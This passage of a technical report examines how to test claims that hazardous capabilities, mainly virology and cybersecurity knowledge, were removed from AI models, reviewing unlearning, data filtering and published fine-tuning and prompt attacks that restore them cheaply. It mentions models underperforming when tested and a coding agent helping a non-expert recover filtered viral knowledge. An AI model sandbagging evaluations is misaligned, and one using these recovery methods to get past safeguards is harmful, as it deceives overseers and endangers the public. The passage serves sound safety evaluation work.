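Thinking Machines Lab, which made a marginal-risk claim for its Inkling models, said that finding a model does not advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ease of customization, or its ability to handle images and sound, might make an existing capability easier to use. This addition is useful because two models with equal scores can take very different amounts of work to use.

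Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but it is much weaker as a standing rule, because every developer can make the same argument and nobody is responsible for the total risk. A standard could ask developers to report the cost of the cheapest alternative but still hold them to a fixed limit on dangerous performance. It could also compare new models with those available on a fixed date, so that the baseline doesn't rise with every release.

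### Why a budget needs a date

An attack that is too expensive this year may be cheap in three years. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which cost $1 million at 2021 prices, could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. That is a twentyfold drop in five years, or about 45% a year. If attacks on Heron became cheaper at the same rate, the $50,000 attack would cost about $15,000 after two years.

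The skill an attacker needs is also falling. In March 2026, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to repeat an expert's partial recovery of the viral knowledge that Evo 2's developers had filtered out. The work took a weekend and about $760, compared with several weeks for the expert, and the agent never refused. On a rough reading of the Common Criteria table, the expert's attack would score about 10 points (Enhanced-Basic) and Lukosiute's about 4 (Basic).

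Several details make this result less dramatic. Lukosiute already knew how to train models and could use published training code that the expert didn't have. The retrained Evo 2 clearly improved at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues also judged the danger low because other public models already did better than the retrained one, which is the marginal-risk argument again. Even so, they reported that the agent had done all the hard parts, so a safeguard that relies on attackers being unable to program now looks fragile.

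Common Criteria recognizes that an attacker may need little expertise, because other people can create attack tools and distribute them freely. Evaluators also assume that their knowledge of attacks goes out of date. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if the earlier search was done 30 days or more before the final report.

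Data may not get cheaper the way computing does, because a laboratory still has to do the experiments. A claim that depends on hazardous data being scarce could therefore last longer than one that depends on computing being expensive, but only until somebody publishes the data.

A developer can respond to cheaper attacks on a hosted model by improving its safeguards, but someone who downloads a model's weights in 2026 will be able to attack them with the tools available in 2029. A developer releasing open weights should therefore choose an attacker budget that covers the years in which the capability will still be dangerous, not just the week of release. At a minimum, it should date the budget and state it in computation as well as money.

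### A novice and a funded group

Suppose Heron's company is deciding whether to offer the model only as a service or to release its weights, and wants to consider two invented attackers. The novice has a biology degree, no experience of training models, a coding agent, $1,000 and three weeks. The funded group has experts in biology and machine learning, $2 million for computing and six months. Using the Common Criteria points, and assuming that both know only public information about Heron, the strongest attack each could attempt would score roughly as follows:

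| Factor | Novice, service | Novice, open weights | Group, service | Group, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 17 | 17 |
| Expertise | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 39 | 32 |

The totals fall when the company releases the weights because the points measure obstacles the attacker must overcome, and an attacker who has the file no longer needs to keep an account open for weeks without the company noticing. But the novice with 4 points can retrain Heron, while the novice with 8 can only send it requests. Both count as Basic, so the category alone doesn't show the most important difference between them.

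The table also underrates the novice's skill. The coding agent is standard equipment because anyone can subscribe to one, so it adds no points even if it does the work of an expert. A standard for AI models would have to test what a novice can do with current agents instead of assuming that a novice can't do much.

The funded group is rated Beyond High under either release, and even the strictest Common Criteria evaluation doesn't require a product to resist attacks worth 25 points or more. If Heron's company follows that practice, it can pass without considering the group. That may be acceptable for a smartcard, but for help with biological weapons, the company should either test against such a group or state plainly that its claim doesn't cover one.

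For the service, the company could reasonably make separate claims about the two attackers. If the group finds a way past the safeguards and publishes it, the company can block it before many novices use it. With open weights, the group could restore the capability once and post the new file, and the novice would only have to download it.

Smartcard evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, for example once someone has published a script, and then add the two scores. They follow the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), a set of rules shared by European certification bodies. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, makes the same distinction for other hardware in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023). According to GlobalPlatform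 (2026), an industry association for secure devices, the smartcard rules give 6 points for an attack that takes more than four months to find and 10 for one that takes more than four months to repeat.

For open weights, the developer should report the two costs separately, because the group may spend $2 million while every later user spends nothing. People already share modified models this way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that developers and hobbyists have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A claim that Heron's open weights resist novices therefore holds only until someone more capable succeeds and shares the result.

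## Designing tests whose negative results count as evidence

Once a standard has defined the attacker, testers try to recover the capability from the model, and the developer hopes they fail. But testers can easily fail even when the model still has the capability. They may ask about the wrong things, ask in a format the model handles badly, or use an attack too clumsy to recover anything from any model. A negative result supports a removal claim only if the test's design makes these other explanations unlikely.

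### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

Researchers can't publish a list of questions about building a biological weapon, because the list might help someone build one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore covers neighboring topics, which is why its name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and consultants wrote its four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions test knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, lies close to it or forms one component of it. The first version had 4,157 questions. The version researchers now use has 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method.

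Li and colleagues checked whether the proxy worked by testing two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. In all four comparisons, scores on the private questions were similar to scores on the public ones. Four comparisons are few, and the private questions came from the same writers in the same format, but this is more validation than most benchmarks get.

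WMDP mostly tests whether a model knows facts. Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. High scores are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on the biology questions of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI applied a biosecurity filter to the training data of gpt-oss, but the model can still answer most of WMDP's biology questions. The filter may have removed the more dangerous material that WMDP deliberately leaves out.

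### Whether 31% and 29% are just guessing

Li and colleagues also used WMDP to test their own unlearning method, CUT. (The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* instead presents RMU, which several of the studies below tested.) CUT lowered the score of Yi-34B, an open-weight model, from 76.3% to 30.9% in biology and from 45.8% to 29.2% in cybersecurity. They described the reduced scores as near random accuracy. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the work, made the slightly stronger claim that CUT reduced performance "to random chance".

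Guessing on four options gives 25% on average, and 31% and 29% look close to that. Whether they really differ from it depends on the number of questions. A model that guesses on *n* questions gets a score that varies around 25% with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*). About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of 25%:

| Number of questions | Range for guessing (95%) | A score of 31% | A score of 29% |
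|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5% to 33.5% | Could be guessing | Could be guessing |
| 408 (WMDP chemistry) | 20.8% to 29.2% | Above guessing | Could be guessing |
| 1,520 (WMDP biology, first version) | 22.8% to 27.2% | Above guessing | Above guessing |
| 2,225 (WMDP cybersecurity, first version) | 23.2% to 26.8% | Above guessing | Above guessing |

Yi-34B's scores were 5.3 standard errors above guessing in biology and 4.6 in cybersecurity, so the model was not just guessing. The calculation assumes independent questions, but some WMDP questions are near duplicates. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) kept only 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions after an aggressive search for overlaps. Even if only a quarter of the questions counted, both scores would still be slightly above the range expected from guessing.

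The difference from chance is real but small. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 31% means it can answer about 8% of the questions without guessing, and 29% means about 5%. By the same calculation, Yi-34B could have answered about 68% of the biology questions without guessing before unlearning. CUT therefore had a large effect on this test, and describing the result as "random chance" overstated that effect only a little.

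To test a removal claim, the tester should compare the model's score with the reference model's, rather than with the 25% expected from guessing. The reference model will probably score above 25%, and the test needs enough questions to detect a difference that matters between the two models.

The invented test of Heron had too few questions. The strongest attack reached 41 points, over the limit of 38, but with 300 four-option questions the 95% margin is about 7.5 points either way, so the company could argue that Heron failed by chance. A score of 35 would have passed, even though the true figure might well have been over the limit. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,200 questions, more than WMDP has. A standard should therefore settle in advance whom the uncertainty counts against. For a safety claim that should be the developer, so a model would pass only if the top of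 its 95% range were below the limit.

### What WMDP++ adds

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) introduces WMDP++, an extension of WMDP that adds a stricter check for collateral damage and a score for the model's performance under attack.

Researchers usually check for collateral damage with MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Few of these are close to the hazardous topics, so a model could lose most of its knowledge of virology with little change in its score. Diamant and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write harmless "boundary questions", 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, that are as technical as WMDP's and on nearby subjects. After unlearning biology with RMU, Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about 1 point lower on MMLU and 3 points lower on MMLU's school and college biology questions. Its score on the boundary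 questions fell from 98% to 47%.

The second addition is the highest WMDP score that a model reaches under any of several prompting attacks. This score can differ widely between methods that perform about the same without an attack. RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's biology score from 69% to 25%, and SimNPO lowered it to 26%. Under attack, the RMU version reached only 28%, while the SimNPO version reached 60%.

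Diamant and colleagues interpret the 28% as robust erasure, but their own collateral damage scores suggest general damage instead. The same RMU version fell from 60% to 40% on MMLU and from 100% to 26%, about chance level, on the boundary questions. A model too damaged to answer ordinary biology questions will also resist attempts to make it answer hazardous ones. This version would fail the first line of the pass condition, which limits the loss of harmless abilities.

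WMDP++ includes no fine-tuning attacks, so a good result gives little information about an open-weight release. Its "highest" score also leaves out the score without an attack. For SimNPO on Zephyr-7B, that score was higher than the reported worst case in both biology (45.6% vs. 41.4%) and cybersecurity (34.0% vs. 33.5%). A human expert checked the cybersecurity boundary questions, but only AI judges checked the biology ones. The original Llama-3-8B answered all 100 of those biology questions correctly despite missing 31% of WMDP's, so they may be easier than intended, or their wording may give away the answers. Still, a fall of 51 points on 100 questions is far too large to be chance.

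### Asking the same thing in different ways

Proud and Fram's November 2026 experiments show how much a test's result can depend on the format of its questions. They used Perl, capital cities and film directors as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, in public models with at most 8 billion parameters.

In one experiment, Proud and Fram trained two copies of the model Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions. Both refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" The researchers then had a much weaker model suggest possible answers, asked the trained copies whether each suggestion was right, and took the one with the strongest "yes". When the true answer was among the suggestions, the copies picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B.

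An attacker would have gained nothing from this, because the weaker model's own most common answer was right more often than the copies were. The rates were 85.2% and 83.7% across all 159 facts, including those where the true answer was never suggested. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the facts while planning the experiment. But for a tester, the 90.8% is still good evidence that the refusals were hiding most of the knowledge.

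A similar gap appeared when RMU was used on geography. The deepest edits lowered the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 47% and 60%, but yes-or-no questions still picked out every true answer. All 24 versions exceeded the limits on collateral damage, so even edits that did too much harm elsewhere left these facts in place.

The evidence from tests on film directors is weaker. After an attack removed their refusals, five models named the right director for at most 46% of test items, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defense. Given four names, they ranked the right one first 94% to 99% of the time. But Proud and Fram used different films for the two measurements, and they kept only attacks that left ranking accuracy at 90% or more, so the high ranking scores partly reflect that selection. The attack was also designed to remove refusals, not to restore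 the facts.

Answer format can also make a recovery look bigger than it was. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) added an optimized string to the front of WMDP's biology questions. The unlearned model then chose the right multiple-choice letter 53.9% of the time, but gave the right answer in its own words only 26.3% of the time. A user who wanted an explanation would have got very little from that attack. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results across formats instead of choosing one.

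Language is another format. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language may not carry over to others, so a test in English alone could miss a capability still available in Hindi.

To test for a skill, the tester has to watch the model do the task. Proud and Fram had models write Perl programs and ran the programs. They also tracked the probability that a model gave to correct solutions, which is easier to measure. When an unlearning method called RepNoise had lowered this probability by a set amount, the models had lost 76% to 93% of their ability to write working programs. When a method called NPO had lowered it by about the same amount, they had lost only 8% to 15%. A developer who reported only the probability could make the two methods look equally effective.

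Failing to write working Perl does not prove that a model has lost the skill. Only edits to a single layer reliably removed half of the Perl ability without exceeding the limits on collateral damage. After training on eight examples, all five models edited this way regained at least half of what they had lost. Edits to all the layers were hard to control. In one run, the share of problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps.

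### Testing the weights that people will run

Proud and Fram also measured how much rounding weights for release affects test results. In two early Perl runs, the drop in the probability of correct solutions was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit models they came from. A test of the 32-bit models would have greatly overstated the removal.

Rounding can also hide a skill that retraining has restored. After removing Perl from a model, Proud and Fram retrained it gently on eight examples and restored some of the skill. About 82% of that gain disappeared when they ran the model in 16 bits (95% interval 51% to 107%). A tester who tried only this attack might conclude that the removal had held. With stronger retraining, nearly all of the gain survived, so rounding is not a defense against retraining.

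These experiments changed the arithmetic used to run the models as well as the stored weights, so rounding may not explain the whole difference. A follow-up that tested four removal methods was inconclusive. In another experiment, rounding canceled 37% to 41% of the intended weight changes, but the number of harmful requests that the models complied with moved by at most 8 out of 200, so counting the changed weights can't replace testing the model's behavior. Testers should therefore measure an attacked model only after converting it, as the pass condition requires.

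### Checking that the attack works

Suppose a developer claims to have removed a model's virology knowledge, and a tester retrains the model on virology papers but its score on a virology test doesn't improve. The knowledge may be gone, or the tester may have chosen poor papers or bad training settings. The tester can check the method with a positive control, by repeating the retraining on a model known to have the capability. If the retraining fails there too, its failure on the first model is not evidence of removal.

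*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of running the same test on a model that has had no unlearning. The study used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, which lets researchers teach a model facts it can't have learned elsewhere. The researchers tried to unlearn two of the authors with four methods, then used prompts such as role-play to get the answers back. The prompts succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time after unlearning and 87.5% of the time on the model with no unlearning. If a fifth method had cut the success rate to 5%, the 87.5% would have been good reason to attribute the drop to the method rather than to weak prompts. The differences among the four methods mean little, because the test had only 40 questions and the automated judge agreed with human reviewers in only seven of ten checks.

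An ordinary model is an easy control because its capabilities aren't suppressed. An attack that works on it may still fail to undo a method that suppresses the capability without removing it. A better control is a model that has the knowledge but whose outputs don't show it.

Proud and Fram used models edited with RMU as a control for testing tPD, a method that tries to locate a fact in the weights before deleting it. Their attacks recovered less than half of what RMU had removed, so they didn't run them on the tPD models. That was the right decision, because a failed attack would have looked like evidence that tPD worked.

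With another method, PISCES, the attacks did work on most of the matched RMU models, while the PISCES models stayed below the recovery threshold. Proud and Fram called the result inconclusive. They had also applied the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features of the model, and several of those versions resisted recovery too, so the edit may have made the models harder to retrain in general. The PISCES models could still learn new facts, though (five of eight, compared with six of eight for the original).

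Deeb and Roger deliberately built a model with hidden knowledge. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the first half still held the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. An auditor could ask a developer to build a similar control from the same kind of model as the one in the claim. The control would still be artificial, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well their result carries over to models whose knowledge is hidden in more natural ways.

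A model may also underperform when someone tests it, so an unattacked score is weak evidence of what it can do.

### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

An attack can also succeed only because the tester supplied the knowledge. Diamant and colleagues dropped one attack from WMDP++ for this reason. A second AI model writes the prompts for that attack, and some of them contained the answer or a strong hint. One prompt explained that a particular substance was not a component of a vaccine, just before a question that asked which substance was not in it.

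Feng and colleagues argue that less obvious versions of this problem make many results inconclusive. They took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. It then did significantly better on other TOFU questions that it had not trained on. Facts about one invented author shouldn't help answer questions about another, so Phi-1.5 had probably learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. Researchers who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge.

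They also object to attacks that search for an optimized prompt. An earlier study had found a 100-token prompt that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on WMDP's biology questions. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits of information, so the prompt could hold about 1,500 bits. Encoding the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt had room for all of those answers.

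This calculation shows only what could have happened. The prompt search used fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have learned the answers to the other 1,290 or so. Feng and colleagues tried to show that it was possible by training a small Llama model on the test until it had memorized the answers, then using that model to find a prompt. The prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The result is worrying, but the prompt might also have helped the original model use knowledge it already had.

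The objection matters for WMDP++ because its most successful attack is of the same type. Part of the SimNPO model's rise to 60% could have come from the prompt. Feng and colleagues suggest giving testers an "injection budget", a fixed limit on how much information an attack may add. They acknowledge that nobody can yet measure that amount reliably.

Deeb and Roger had already published a design that avoids much of the problem. The tester collects independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, and the developer makes the model unlearn all of them. The tester then retrains the model on four fifths of the facts and tests it on the rest. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help the model work out that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975. So if the model gets the held-out facts right after retraining, they must still have been in its weights.

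They used this design on three unlearning methods and three sets of facts that models learn in pretraining. They retrained the unlearned models and the original model in the same way, and the unlearned models then reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy on held-out facts. Guessing contributes to both scores, so the share of knowledge recovered would be somewhat lower, but most of the information had clearly been hidden rather than removed.

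The fourth set of facts was the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught to the model by fine-tuning. The first version of their paper reported recovering these too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate after retraining fell below 35% for two of the three methods, which is close to what guessing would produce.

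The correction didn't affect the other three sets, but it makes tests based on newly taught facts look less reliable. A model may store facts from a short round of fine-tuning more superficially than facts from pretraining, so an unlearning method could remove the fine-tuned facts but only hide the pretrained ones. Deeb and Roger tested only one set of this kind, so they can't be sure. But TOFU also uses facts taught by fine-tuning, so a developer shouldn't use success on TOFU to support a claim of removing virology knowledge that its model learned in pretraining.

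Deeb and Roger could also run a check on the birthdays that the other sets didn't allow, which was to retrain a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%. Guessing would score 25%, and the best of many runs includes some luck, so the facts were close to independent. They couldn't do the same for historical dates, because any capable model has read about those events.

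A more serious limit for removal claims is that Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, and a skill isn't made up of such facts. A model retrained on some programming problems will get better at others whether or not it ever knew how to program. To test for a skill, the tester has to give the reference model the same training and compare how fast the two improve. Deeb and Roger also warn that their test could miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a model's weights, so even a negative result on facts doesn't prove that they were removed.

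### How many failures are enough

Suppose each recovery attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p*, the highest value still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, is the one that makes this chance 5%. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 30 failures, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 10%, and after 300 failures, as high as 1%. An attacker who made 300 attempts with a 1% chance each would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out success by an attacker who can make 300 attempts, a tester needs many more than 300 failures.

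Real attempts aren't independent, so even these bounds are too optimistic. If a tester runs one method 300 times with small variations, the runs will tend to fail for the same reason. In WMDP++, two conversational attacks on a version of Llama-3-8B left its biology score at 24.7%, the same as guessing. Each attack covered all 1,273 questions, so a tester who stopped there would have seen no sign of the missing knowledge in more than 2,500 answers. A third attack, which optimized the prompt, raised the score to 62.5%.

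An inspector who checks randomly chosen parts of a wiped drive can estimate how much data the check might have missed, because they know how large the drive is. Testers checking whether a capability has been removed can't make the same estimate, because nobody has a complete list of possible attacks to sample from. They should therefore report how many different methods they tried as well as the number of runs. Trying a fourth kind of attack will usually provide more evidence than another 300 runs of the first.

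## How well each removal method has held up in public tests

Since 2024, researchers have published enough attacks on removal methods to rank the methods roughly. Unlearning has done worst, since a handful of training steps often restores the capability. Pretraining data filtering has done much better. A newer approach, which trains a capability into a part of the model that the developer can delete, seems to do about as well as filtering. Almost all the tests used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and stand-in subjects such as published virology, medicine or Korean, so this ranking is more reliable than any of the cost figures below.

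### Unlearning

RMU, the unlearning method that other studies most often use for comparison, changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading. It trains the model until hazardous text produces activations close to noise at chosen layers, while harmless text produces nearly the same activations as before. The model then answers questions about viruses badly because its later layers receive only noise.

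*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that this effect was easy to reverse. According to Proud and Fram's summary, training an RMU model on unrelated data restored its benchmark accuracy. Unrelated data can't teach virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

The broadest comparison comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked each result in 11 ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights. The table gives WMDP biology scores for six of the methods, with two measures of general ability:

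| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
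| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting would have looked excellent to a tester limited to prompts. Che and colleagues also gave it the highest overall grade, 0.96, where a perfect method would get 1. The grade is the fall in the hazardous score minus the loss of general ability, divided by how far the original model scored above guessing. If the same formula used the hazardous score after the strongest attack, the grade would be about 0.07, assuming the attack did no further damage to general ability.

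Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, each a single update of the weights from a small batch of text. TAR was the only method that kept the score below 57%, but its model could barely write fluent text. This damage partly explains why it resisted attack, as it does for the RMU model that lost its ordinary biology knowledge in the WMDP++ tests.

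The tampering results are useful for hosted models too. Fine-tuning attacks generally raised scores more than the best prompt attacks did, and the success of the two kinds of attack was correlated. A developer could therefore use a short fine-tuning attack to estimate cautiously how much prompts nobody has thought of yet might raise scores.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), several unlearning methods slowed relearning when each update to the weights was small, but none prevented it once the researchers tried a sufficient range of update sizes. They trained on 1,020 WMDP questions and tested on another 255, so part of the improvement may have come from learning how the questions were written, the problem Feng and colleagues described. The result still shows that a tester who tries only one training setting can greatly overestimate a method's resistance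 to relearning.

A more recent review, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), covered three families of methods in work up to mid-2026 and found none that left a model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be unlearned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that nobody has yet thoroughly compared all the types of tamper-resistant training in one benchmark, so a better method could exist without being recognized.

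### Defenses that failed under other people's tests

Some defenses are designed to survive fine-tuning. TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they stop working. SEAM links harmful and harmless skills so that training the model to be more harmful also makes it worse at everything else. In the original papers' tests, both defenses held up well against the attacks they were designed to stop.

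In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked defended models with simple, well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defense and the set of requests. On one set, the share rose from 2% to 73% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, and from 5% to 28% for the same model with TAR.

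Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of their main attack worked, which favors the attacker. But ten variants chosen in advance achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average, so the generous counting explains only a little of the result. Kuo and colleagues were testing whether models would keep refusing, so the failures show that TAR and SEAM had left the harmful knowledge in place.

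TAR had already done badly elsewhere. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) chose not to compare against it because it was expensive and delicate to train. They also cite a study by Qi and colleagues of how durable such safeguards are. Like Che and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged unrelated abilities.

A likely reason for these failures is that each team trained its defense against a narrow class of attacks and then tested it on similar ones. *Open Technical Problems* suggests training against a more diverse set. For a removal claim, the simpler remedy is to have someone outside the team that built the defense choose the attacks.

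### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran an experiment that helps explain why unlearning fails. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs on both English and Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean about as well as any method could achieve.

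When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random starting weights to imitate the oracle, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The researchers saw the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ greatly in how quickly they recover a skill.

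Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. Lee and colleagues turned their finding into a method by unlearning a capability in the usual way and then distilling the result into a randomly initialized model. The new model learns the old one's remaining behavior but mostly doesn't acquire the capabilities that unlearning only suppressed. To save computing, they also tried adding random noise to the existing weights and repairing the damage with distillation. At its strongest setting, this variant matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing, and it required labeling only 0.01% of the training data.

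The results on a realistic model were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, the method made hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance of robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data. That is plausible, but a developer with more computing power would have to test it. Developers often distill large models into ones that are cheaper to run, and adding an unlearning step beforehand would require little extra computing.

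### Filtering a language model's training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained one model on unfiltered data. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to keep some harmless documents that the strictest filter would have dropped. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

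The unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP biology, where the researchers had chosen to stop. The filtered models scored at about chance on questions without answer options and somewhat above it on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Circuit breaking, a post-training defense that scrambles activations when the model handles the target subject, did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice until someone attacked it.

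Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on biology papers close to the hazardous subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the post-training defenses did.

The filtered models were much less resistant when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model that lacks virology knowledge may therefore still be able to help with virology if it can search the web. Adding circuit breaking to the filter blocked this route, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage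 together. A removal claim should state whether the attacker may give the model documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered more finely, using medicine as a stand-in. They removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams, got slightly worse at biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

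On medical text, the largest token-filtered model only matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, a slowdown of about 7,000 times. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times. These slowdowns measure how much capability the filtered model lacks, not how hard it is to restore. To bring the token-filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, an attacker needed only about 13 times as many tokens as after RMU. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

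The last figure is hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. The two teams used different subjects, models and defenses, and defined recovery differently, so either result could be typical. Assuming that filtering always multiplies the effort an attacker needs by ten would be unwise until somebody tests both filters on the same model.

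### Filtering models of proteins and DNA

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurements of the effort needed to restore a removed capability. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Each filtered model could therefore be compared with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, a comparison that most developers' claims lack.

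Filtering clearly weakened the 3-billion-parameter model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. The average correlation with laboratory rankings fell by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements and hardly changed across 186 non-viral sets. Most of the decline was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the only one for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a decline. An average over all viruses can therefore hide families that the filter barely affected.

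They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and recorded how much computing it took to match the unfiltered twin. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and Maiwald and colleagues assumed that an attacker would achieve 34% of that. The upper figure then works out as

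24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 71,000 seconds, or about 20 hours.

At $4 an hour, that comes to about $80. The published range is $47 to $79. Recovery made the model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of what the attacker regained on viral ones.

Restoring a removed capability takes more computing in larger models. The computing required rose 9- to 16-fold between 150 million and 650 million parameters, and 3- to 6-fold between 650 million and 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but results from so few sizes, with one training run each, don't support a forecast. They also found that larger protein models needed a bigger share of their original training to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models.

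The evidence on Evo 2 is less complete. Wei, Siegel and Henderson found some viral capability in it, and Lukosiute restored some for about $760. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well the model would have done without the filter, so researchers can show that an attack raises the model's score, but not what fraction of the lost capability was restored.

### Most tamper-resistant, and under $100 to undo

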